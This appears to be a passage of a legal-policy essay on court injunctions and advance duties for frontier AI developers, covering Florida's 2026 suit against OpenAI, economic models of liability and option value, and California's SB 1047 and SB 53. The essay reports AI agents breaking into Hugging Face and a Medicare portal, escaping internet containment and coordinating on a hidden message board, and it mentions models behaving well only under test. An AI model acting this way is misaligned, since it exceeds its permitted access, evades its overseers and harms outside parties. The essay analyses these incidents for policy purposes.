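The two sides then spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) explains that OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that the complaint relied partly on a federal children's privacy law. On July 10, Florida asked Judge Cannon to send it back and accused OpenAI of trying to delay. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face the next day. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that Cannon had returned the case to state court because she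 had no jurisdiction.

On September 28, Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. It asks the judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent third-party safeguards and approval. The order would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of children's data, and stop OpenAI from advertising the chatbot as safe or reliable. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Uthmeier also wants a warning at every login and a chatbot that does not use first-person language.

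Most of these requests concern harm to young users. Uthmeier cites research linking heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness among teenagers, and a finding that a third of adolescent users have chosen to discuss serious matters with AI instead of people. For the request about new models, he cites the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and the access to Australia's Medicare portal, and mentions attempts to get into the US Commerce Department's systems. He also relies on a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) points out that most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

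Uthmeier also uses OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. He quotes Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, saying that there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and that he doubted the company was on track to reduce it enough. He also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that developers should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can control them. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the motion describes this as "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) also quotes it as saying that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to resist the Sirens.

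These statements are useful evidence because OpenAI would struggle to dismiss them as uninformed, and Christiano's addresses how soon the harm might come. But none identifies a model that would cause it, and Altman was describing a standard, not admitting that OpenAI had failed to meet it. If courts issue orders against companies based on such warnings, executives may also stop giving them.

Florida may not need to prove irreparable harm. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing a consumer protection statute that expressly allows injunctions only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning. If the judge agrees, Florida avoids the part of the test that is hardest to meet for a catastrophe. It still has to show that OpenAI probably broke the law, and a ban on new models fits a consumer protection claim poorly. If OpenAI misled customers about ChatGPT's safety, a judge could cure that by ordering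 it to stop and to warn them. To justify the ban, Florida would need to persuade the judge that training new models is itself an unfair trade practice or a nuisance.

OpenAI argues in separate lawsuits over the university shooting that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The same defense could weaken Florida's strict liability claim, though not necessarily its trade practices claim.

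In a public response to the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards, and that policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause makes a catastrophe less imminent for now, but OpenAI can end it at any time. American courts are generally reluctant to drop a case merely because the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct, since it could start again. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* identifies OpenAI's control over the pause as the practical difference between the two positions, because Florida wants an outsider to approve any new model while the case lasts.

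The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By then the motion had been pending for about seven weeks.

### What a judge would have to know

A 2023 class action sought to freeze work on OpenAI's products until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. No court ordered the freeze. The 2026 suits ask for different orders, and a judge would have to settle a different question to enforce each one.

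| Who is asking | Whom the order would bind | What it would forbid | What the judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, September 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | New models without third-party safeguards and approval | Who counts as independent, and what they must check |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Self-improving models, unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | Whether a model's values match those of people |
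| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five American developers | Systems more capable than each company's best current model | How to compare the capabilities of two models |

Researchers do not know how to answer the eight states' question reliably. The nonprofits' question is easier, but a new model might be better at translation and no better at hacking, and *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) does not describe a measure for deciding which improvements count. Florida would leave the technical judgment to a third party. But Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, so a county judge would still have to say what the third party should look for, in effect designing a licensing system for one company.

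Judges can appoint neutral experts to help assess the science, though they seldom do. In a 2009 article on the collider case, the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that a judge who cannot assess the science can still examine the people vouching for it, for example by asking whether they have a stake in the answer. This approach would work for AI too, but it would show only whether to trust an assurance, not how dangerous the model is.

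The facts that would show the danger are mostly in the developer's logs, which a plaintiff can ask for early. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked a San Francisco court for quick access to evidence along with an emergency order over one ChatGPT user's account. Doe knew which account she was worried about, but before the summer of 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew that its agents had a message board, so nobody could have asked for its contents.

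Courts also expect proof in a particular form. Vermont, for example, requires "specific facts shown by affidavit" for a temporary restraining order. The Vermont Judiciary set out this rule in a case where a man tried to stop software updates that he believed would end four AI "presences". A sworn statement from a worried expert that some future model may escape would probably not be enough. An employee who had seen a model escape could provide much better evidence.

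Even a well-founded order binds only the parties and the people who act with them. Florida's order would not bind Google or a Chinese developer, and the nonprofits' suit names no foreign companies. Tom's Hardware doubts that Florida's order could control development outside the state, because the statute describes such injunctions as "effective throughout the state". An order against publishing a model's weights would also be useless once other people had copies.

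*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) shows how these limits combine. A federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that if he wrongly allowed publication and nuclear war followed, "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot". This is about the clearest example of a judge treating irreversible harm as a reason to act early. But six months later a newspaper not bound by the order printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

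### When the order is the mistake

Florida's request covers "any" AI models, so read literally it would stop OpenAI from building a small fraud-detection model or a better monitor for its own agents. A long halt could also let less careful competitors overtake OpenAI. A judge weighing the public interest would also have to consider federal policy. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes a December 2025 executive order, under which AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", though an order to federal agencies does not repeal Florida's consumer law.

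Courts normally protect defendants against mistaken orders by making the plaintiff post a bond, which pays for the defendant's losses if the judge should have refused the order. Florida judges can waive the bond when the state is the plaintiff. California generally requires one from private plaintiffs, and no nonprofit could guarantee the billions of dollars that five developers might lose. The judge would have to either set a bond the nonprofit couldn't afford or set one far below the possible loss, which could leave the developers without full compensation if the order was a mistake.

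An earlier fear of an irreversible release turned out to be exaggerated. In 1984, federal judge John Sirica stopped University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with bacteria genetically altered to protect them from frost. The Foundation on Economic Trends, an activist group, feared what the bacteria might do outdoors. An appeals court upheld the ban on that experiment in 1985 but lifted a wider ban on similar experiments. Sirica's order delayed the test by about three years, until 1987, and the test caused no known harm.

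Federal law required officials to assess the environmental effects before approving the release, and Sirica found that they had not done so adequately. A judge can make that finding without being a biologist or deciding whether the bacteria were dangerous.

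## Why irreversibility is a reason for duties in advance

The law that Judge Sirica enforced in the frost case imposed an advance duty on officials. Such duties cost money even if nothing goes wrong, so a legislature needs a reason to impose them on AI developers instead of leaving harm to the courts. Economists have offered two reasons. The first is that the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the harm would be very large, whether or not anyone could repair it. The second is that waiting is valuable when a decision could cause irreversible harm, because anything people learn afterward comes too late to change the decision.

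### Four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors for choosing between liability and regulation to control a risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether anybody would sue them, and how much each system costs to run. The table applies these factors to two harms. In one, a developer's agents break into a company's computers and do $5 million of damage. In the other, a criminal uses a model to start a pandemic that costs $10 trillion.

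| Factor | Break-in, $5 million | Pandemic, $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The developer, which favors liability | Still mostly the developer, which favors liability |
| Ability to pay | The developer can pay, which favors liability | No company can pay, which favors regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Fairly good if the victim can identify the developer, which favors liability | Low, which favors regulation |
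| Running costs | Lawsuits cost money only after harm, which favors liability | Small next to the harm, so they hardly count against regulation |

Knowledge is the only factor that favors liability in both cases, because developers know their own systems best.

Inspectors need salaries even in years without accidents, which is wasteful if accidents are small and rare. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect, and an agency that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.01 percentage points.

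Shavell thinks existing law broadly follows this pattern, with lawsuits handling ordinary accidents and regulators directly restricting many activities that endanger health or the environment. Frontier AI does not fit clearly into either group, because the same model can give one customer bad tax advice and help another make a pathogen.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows how the factors trade off. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the average, so it must set one standard for all companies.

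Suppose that half of all developers could cause an accident costing $100 million, and the other half could cause one costing $4.9 billion. Each developer's chance of an accident is 1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is its spending on precautions in millions of dollars. The next table uses these invented numbers and assumes that victims always sue. The total cost is spending on precautions plus expected harm.

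| Arrangement | Spending by a low-harm developer | Spending by a high-harm developer | Average total cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $9 million | $69 million | $79 million |
| One standard for all | $49 million | $49 million | $99 million |
| Liability, developers own $1.6 billion | $9 million | $39 million | $90 million |
| Liability, developers own $400 million | $9 million | $19 million | $142 million |

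The common standard makes the low-harm developer spend $40 million too much and lets the high-harm developer spend $20 million too little. It does better than liability when developers own $400 million, but worse when they own $1.6 billion. A low chance of a lawsuit weakens liability much as limited assets do. A high-harm developer with $1.6 billion but only a one-in-four chance of having to pay would take as little care as one with $400 million that was certain to pay.

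A common standard is also more efficient when the companies it covers resemble each other. Frontier developers use similar methods and train models of roughly similar ability, so one set of rules should suit them better than it would suit all businesses that use AI.

Shavell finds that legislatures should usually combine regulation with liability. If the threat of damages has some force, the companies that could do the most harm will exceed the required standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. If the threat is weak enough, no company does more than the rules require, and liability adds nothing. Lawsuits can therefore make up for modest rules on smaller AI harms, but preventing catastrophes depends almost entirely on the rules.

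Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies do not. Companies that underestimate a danger they all share will take too little care, and the regulator can correct this by raising the standard. An agency that collected confidential incident reports from every frontier developer might be in that position. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all found that their models had hacked real systems during tests, but each company probably knew little about the others' cases before the disclosures.

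Shavell's model gives the same result whether a $4.9 billion loss is permanent or could be repaired with money. Irreversibility matters once people can learn something between one decision and the next.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile even when the delay is costly. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A landowner can build now or later but cannot restore the land afterwards. The owner does not yet know whether building will be worthwhile but will find out before the later date. Building now gives up the chance to use that information, and economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

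The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion if the system is safe and −$200 billion if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 4%. The developer could first run a test that always detects danger, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe release to $8 billion.

| Choice | If the system is safe (96%) | If it is dangerous (4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
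| Release now | 10 | −200 | 1.6 |
| Test, and release only if it passes | 8 | 0 | 7.68 |
| Wait without testing, then release | 8 | −200 | −0.32 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, if 5 would undo the harm | 10 | −5 | 9.4 |

Releasing now has a positive average, so it looks worthwhile to anyone who compares it only with never releasing. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author", have made this sort of mistake by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages. If R is the result of releasing later and E stands for an average, the option value is

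E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

Here E[max(R, 0)] is the average result for somebody who decides after seeing the test, and it equals 7.68. The other term, max(E[R], 0), is the result for somebody who has to decide without the test. That person would not release after the delay, because the average result of releasing would be −0.32, and so gets 0. The option value is therefore 7.68. It cannot be negative, since somebody who learns nothing useful from the test can still make the choice they would have made without it.

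If the developer could undo the harm for 5, releasing now would be the best choice, and the test would waste almost 2. Testing is better than correcting mistakes afterwards only when the harm costs more than 48 to repair. The argument therefore also applies to harm that can be reversed, as long as repair is expensive enough. This matches Sunstein's continuum between easy and impossible restoration.

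In this example, no law is needed if the developer expects to bear the whole loss of 200, because it would then run the test voluntarily. But a developer with assets of only 20 could lose no more than that. Releasing now would be worth 8.8 to it on average and testing first only 7.68, so it would release without testing. It would test first only if it stood to lose more than 48.

Competition makes this worse. If a rival would win customers during the test, a safe release afterwards might be worth only 4 to the developer, and the developer would then test only if it stood to lose more than 144. The public loses much less from the delay, because customers can use the rival's product in the meantime. Requiring every developer to test would remove most of the developer's disadvantage, unless the rule couldn't reach some important rivals.

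Real tests also miss things. If a test catches a share d of dangerous systems, testing first is worth

7.68 − 8 × (1 − d)

This is more than 1.6 whenever d is above 0.24, so testing is worthwhile in this example even if it misses three dangerous systems in four. A system that does its damage during the test counts as a miss, and the Hugging Face attack shows that this can happen. A test that caught every dangerous system could reject up to 79% of safe ones and still be better than releasing immediately.

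These thresholds depend heavily on the chance of danger. If that chance were below about 1%, releasing now would be better than running even a perfect test. Postponing a decision also gains nothing unless the decision-maker learns by waiting, as Fisher stresses and the row for waiting without a test shows. By this argument, a six-month pause in training is worth little unless people use it to find something out.

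In Fisher's version, the owner learns just by waiting. But some dangers of an AI system may appear only once people use it, so waiting in the laboratory would not reveal them. A release to a few hundred customers might be a better test, provided that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can withdraw the system. The release would then be partly reversible.

Economists disagree about how well the original result applies to such intermediate choices. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise linearly. Later work suggested that the prospect of learning could sometimes justify a larger initial irreversible commitment. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that there are fewer exceptions than others had claimed, and that two real ones are "somewhat special" and probably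 unimportant in practice. Fisher co-wrote the original paper, so they are not neutral. But they do refute one supposedly necessary condition with a numerical counterexample, and they argue on more general grounds that a second is not necessary either.

### Precaution and its limits

Lawyers have a looser version of the same idea, the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry". Versions of it appear in environmental treaties and declarations. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental harm merely because they lack "full scientific certainty". In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers weak versions like this sensible. They let officials weigh costs, and they rule out only the argument that action must wait for complete proof.

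Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require protection against any possible danger even when the evidence is speculative and the protection is expensive. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, so a strong principle forbids every option. People who think it gives a clear answer have usually considered only one of the dangers. A country that closes its nuclear plants as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. An AI model that could help doctors recognize a new epidemic might also help a criminal start one, so a strong principle forbids both releasing the model and withholding it.

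His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* keeps a narrower principle, under which regulators accept extra losses to keep their options open. In the example, where a safe release is worth 10, a perfect test would be worth running as long as the loss from delay was less than about 8.3. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) separates the value of keeping options open from another reason for precaution, that some losses are unique and therefore different in kind. People can believe that human extinction is uniquely bad without calculating option value, but a regulator cannot work out from that belief which test to require or how long to wait for it.

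*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for taking precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic. First, people sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Second, politicians may delay without good reason when they must pay for a precaution now and its benefits will come much later. Third, nobody can assign a probability to some dangers. Economists call this "uncertainty", as opposed to "risk", where the probabilities are known.

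When there are no probabilities, a decision-maker can use maximin, which means picking the choice with the least bad worst outcome. In the release example, the worst outcome is −200 for releasing now, −200 for releasing after an imperfect test, since the test might miss the danger, and 0 for never releasing. Maximin would therefore forbid every release that relies on an imperfect test, so it is too strict to use alone unless the likely benefits are small. It also leaves out any harm that withholding a system might do, such as the epidemic that doctors recognize too late.

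### When review cannot replace prevention

A recent mathematical result appears to make a stronger case for prevention. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a company whose AI agents can take harmful actions, such as sending money abroad. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but their preliminary August 2026 paper gives only their own views. The company can review actions and block bad ones, or make actions easier to reverse. Its third control, and the only one that counts as prevention, is to make some actions impossible, for example by never giving an agent permission to make large transfers.

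The company wants to limit its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Let θ be the smallest loss from an irreversible action, and p the chance of such an action in a session. Without prevention, Nagaraj and Lee prove, that average is at least

θ × min(1, p ÷ 0.01)

In the illustration, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so the average loss in the worst sessions is at least about $30,000, well above the company's limit of $2,500. No amount of review or reversibility can bring the loss below that limit, so the company has to prevent at least some of the actions. A designer can make this calculation before building anything.

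The theorem depends on Nagaraj and Lee's explicit assumption that review and reversibility have no effect on irreversible actions. For reversibility this is close to a definition, but for review it is a substantial claim, and most of the conclusion follows from it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if a reviewer can block some irreversible actions. They describe the theorem as a claim about how a particular system works, to be defended case by case, not as a universal law.

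On the paper's own numbers, though, a reviewer would have to stop more than 98% of the transfers to meet the limit. Most of the transfers are larger than $50,000, so the actual average loss in the worst sessions is about $148,000. In a separate simulation, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines but cannot examine everything when it flags many at once. About 6.6 irreversible actions per 10,000 sessions still get through, or 660 a year for a company that runs a million sessions a year. All these numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from real systems.

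The paper also classes a bank transfer of about $80,000 as catastrophic, though a court could easily compensate for it. The theorem applies to legal remedies only by analogy. A court acts later than any reviewer inside the company, so if the reviewer is too late to stop an irreversible action, the court is too. This matters for an escaped pathogen but hardly matters for harms that courts can compensate.

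Much of what lawyers would call review counts as prevention here. Nagaraj and Lee accept a system that sends every irreversible action through a separate channel with its own authorization, which resembles an appeal that automatically suspends a deportation. Their result therefore supports requiring approval before the act and gives little reason to doubt human judgment as such.

Prevention can also fail. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they found a way onto it. The theorem treats a prevented action as impossible. That is realistic for a permission that an agent never had, but much less realistic for a barrier that a capable system can probe for weaknesses. An advance duty to contain a system therefore prevents harm only to the extent that the containment works.

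The paper also gives an economic reason not to leave prevention to each company. When companies' systems are connected, a successful attack on one can spread to the rest. A company that invests in prevention also protects the others but pays the whole cost, so it invests too little. The gap between private and public benefit grows with the number of companies an attack could reach.

### What regulators and lists of dangers miss

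The strongest practical objection to duties in advance is that regulators know less than developers. Shavell's model includes this disadvantage and still favors regulation when liability is weak enough, but it assumes that the regulator knows how much each precaution reduces the chance of an accident. Even AI developers often do not know this. An agency could require a test that catches 10% of dangerous systems, which in the release example would be worse than no test.

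Advance duties differ in how much they require officials to know. To set a fee equal to the expected harm, officials must estimate that harm for every model. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, counts it as an advantage of liability that it requires no such estimate. He recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for cases in which nobody would sue. Officials need to know much less to impose a duty to keep logs, report incidents and test for specified abilities, and such a duty produces the information they lack. It may be reasonable to impose these duties first and stricter ones later, although a duty to report does not help with a danger whose first incident is a catastrophe.

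Tran objects that even a sophisticated list of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real-world use. Tran argues that legislators have concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens after harm, including who pays and how victims get help. Tran mentions regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, as one way for regulators to learn about dangers they had not predicted.

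This is a good objection to checklist duties, because a developer that has tested for every danger on the list may be confident without good reason. But some precautions do not depend on knowing the danger in advance. Building codes require fire exits however a fire might start, and a developer can keep the ability to withdraw a model without knowing why it might need to. Option value supports such precautions most strongly when people know least, because there is more to learn.

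A list can also be useful without being complete. In the release example, it had to cover only about a quarter of the dangerous systems. Tran's alternative, better compensation, could not replace prevention for catastrophic harms, which Tran writes would exceed any single country's capacity to regulate or remedy.

### Caution can be irreversible too

Delay can cause permanent losses. If a regulator delays a medical AI system that would save lives, the resulting deaths are as permanent as those caused by a dangerous system. Rules can also outlast the reason for them. Licensed developers may lobby to keep a licensing requirement because it keeps out new competitors, and researchers who move abroad or change careers may not return when the rule ends. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* accepts that both regulating and failing to regulate can cause irreversible losses. For instance, a factory owner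 who installs expensive pollution equipment cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

Suppose that in the release example the pause for testing sometimes becomes permanent even though the system is safe, because a temporary rule turns into a ban. With a perfect test and a 4% chance of danger, testing first remains better unless this happens more than 79% of the time. If the chance of danger is 1.5%, a 13% chance of a permanent pause is enough to make releasing now better. Two people can therefore agree about how often governments turn temporary rules into bans and still disagree about whether to require testing first, because one of them thinks the system is more likely to be dangerous.

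A legislature can limit the burden of a rule by writing in an expiry date, so that the rule lapses unless a majority votes to renew it. This prevents rules from surviving only because nobody bothers to repeal them. But a rule could also lapse because a divided legislature cannot agree to renew it, even if models have become more dangerous since it passed.

### Very small chances of enormous harm

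The last objection, which also applies to the *Mathews* test, is that the argument could be used to stop any project, because an opponent can imagine a disaster large enough to change the result. Suppose the chance that a system is dangerous is only one in a billion, but the harm would be 200 billion instead of 200. The expected harm is then 200, far more than in the original example, and the average outcome of releasing now is about −190.

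The answer given for *Mathews* also applies here, because a delay is worthwhile only if it helps people tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Nobody could check whether a test detects a one-in-a-billion danger that has never occurred. Opponents of delay can also invent tiny chances, such as the chance that the delayed system would have prevented an even worse disaster. If neither side has evidence, the two stories give a legislator no reason to prefer either choice.

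This does not refute the concern about frontier AI, because many people who worry about it put the chance of catastrophe at several percent. At that level, testing is worthwhile in the example even if the harm is not astronomical. But these estimates are judgments, and someone who puts the chance at one in a million has not made an arithmetic mistake.

A legislature could begin by requiring logs and incident reports without first settling the number. It could then impose a mandatory delay only when a model shows a specified dangerous ability in testing or takes part in a serious incident. Officials can check the evidence for both triggers. Such a law would miss a danger that gave neither sign, and a model that behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested.

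## What present laws require of frontier developers before harm occurs

Most legislatures that regulate frontier developers have started by requiring them to publish plans and report incidents. How much further a law goes depends on what a developer must do before it trains or releases a model, who checks compliance, whether anyone can order the developer to stop, and what happens after a breach. California's legislature debated all four in 2024, when it passed a bill that the governor vetoed, and that debate has heavily influenced the state laws passed since.

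### The dispute over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that described, among other things, when they would shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of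 critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's machines, such as those made from published weights. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer who was training such a model. The developer would have set its own conditions for a shutdown, but the bill required it to follow its protocol as written.

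The bill would not have required anyone to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime, and called its risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The developer would have judged first whether its own model's risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have disputed that judgment only in court. Business groups still thought the bill went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that its requirements were vague or infeasible and that developers would be liable for failing to foresee other people's misuse. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, expected the bill to entrench the largest developers.

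Much of the fight over the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* was about what the attorney general could do before anyone was hurt. Under the July 3, 2024 version of the bill, any breach of a developer's safety duties from 2026 on could lead to a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later breaches. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that is up to $50 million for the first breach and $150 million for a later one, even if no one was hurt. But a judge could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if it had already caused harm or was an imminent threat to public safety.

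In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) asked for "deterrence" in place of this enforcement before harm. Developers would have to write and publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol or made materially false statements about it, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. After a catastrophe, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed to it would share liability, even if a criminal had also played a part.

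Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. A state agency with less experience might require the wrong precautions, and the industry might then be stuck with them. This is Shavell's point about whether the company or the regulator knows more, and it was a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules in 2024.

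The other half of the proposal is weaker. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that people who doubted catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". But most of the harm would fall on other people, and the winner's curse makes the developer who doubts the risk the most likely to release a dangerous model. Anthropic accepted in the same letter that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks. Its remedy was liability for catastrophes, the incentive that weakens most as the harm grows.

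The exception for imminent danger would have helped only if the attorney general could learn of the danger in time. In early July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew about its agents' message board, so under Anthropic's rule no official could have acted on it.

Anthropic also proposed changing the remedy of deletion, so that a court would order a developer to keep a minimal number of copies of a model under high security and delete the rest. This would avoid "the irreversible loss of valuable AI resources". The proposal has merit because a judge cannot undo a mistaken deletion, and a securely stored model can be kept until an appeal is decided. But whoever stores the copies must protect them from theft for as long as they exist.

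### What the amendments changed

The legislature amended the bill in August. According to Tech Policy Press, the changes dropped a proposed regulator, cut the attorney general's ability to seek civil penalties before harm occurs, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

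The final version, from August, made fines harder to get than the July version had, and injunctions easier. Under the August version, a developer owed the large penalty only if its breach caused harm or was an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could ask for an injunction without either condition.

In a second letter, dated August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It called the injunction clause "a vector for overreach" but accepted that the attorney general's powers to act before harm were much narrower than they had been.

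The clause mattered because the attorney general would mainly have had to prove that the developer lacked a shutdown capability, whereas a private plaintiff who fears a catastrophe has to persuade a judge that it is likely. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court had already eased the test for injunctions sought by public bodies. If a public body is reasonably likely to prove a breach of a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, and the defendant has to rebut this.

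Suppose a developer spends $500 million on computing power to train a model, cannot shut it down quickly, and has not yet harmed anyone. The table compares what the attorney general could do under the two versions of SB 1047, under Anthropic's July proposal, and under SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

| Rule | What the attorney general could do before any harm |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 version | Seek a penalty of up to $50 million, but no court order unless the danger was imminent |
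| Anthropic's July 2024 proposal | Nothing, unless the developer's own protocol promised a shutdown capability or the danger was imminent |
| SB 1047 as passed | Ask a court to order the developer to build the capability, but seek no penalty unless the danger was imminent |
| SB 53, in force since 2026 | Nothing, unless the developer's own framework promised the capability, and then seek a penalty of up to $1 million |

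Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that it could therefore miss smaller but equally dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security.

### California's SB 53

A year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

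A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. It may publish the report at the same time as the model, so nobody is guaranteed time to read it and object before the release. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

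The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
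3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes loss of control, which is unusual in a statute, but only when a single incident causes enough deaths or damage. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not qualify, even if it were complete. The law also expressly excludes falls in share prices.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework owes up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents. The law gives no one the power to order a developer to stop. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews the incident reports and may pass them to other authorities. From 2027, it must also publish an anonymized yearly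 summary.

SB 53 does provide for one kind of early court order. An employee who works on these risks and suffers retaliation for reporting them can ask for an injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. A judge can therefore quickly protect the person who reports a dangerous test, but SB 53 doesn't empower the judge to halt the test. To try to stop a test, the attorney general has to use older laws, as he did in November when he sued OpenAI for public nuisance.

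Lawmakers removed or weakened several stricter provisions as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one draft required yearly outside audits from 2030. A later analysis by the committee lists last-minute amendments that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internally used models out of public view.

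Anthropic endorsed the bill, preferring its disclosure requirements to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The resulting law resembles the proposal in the company's July 2024 letter. Developers choose the content of their own frameworks, no new agency sets standards, and developers have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had suggested in place of 72 hours. But the legislature left out the third part of Anthropic's plan, shared liability after a catastrophe, which the company had offered as a stronger deterrent in exchange for relaxed enforcement before harm. Existing tort law still applies, with all its limits.

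### Would the July 2026 attack have counted?

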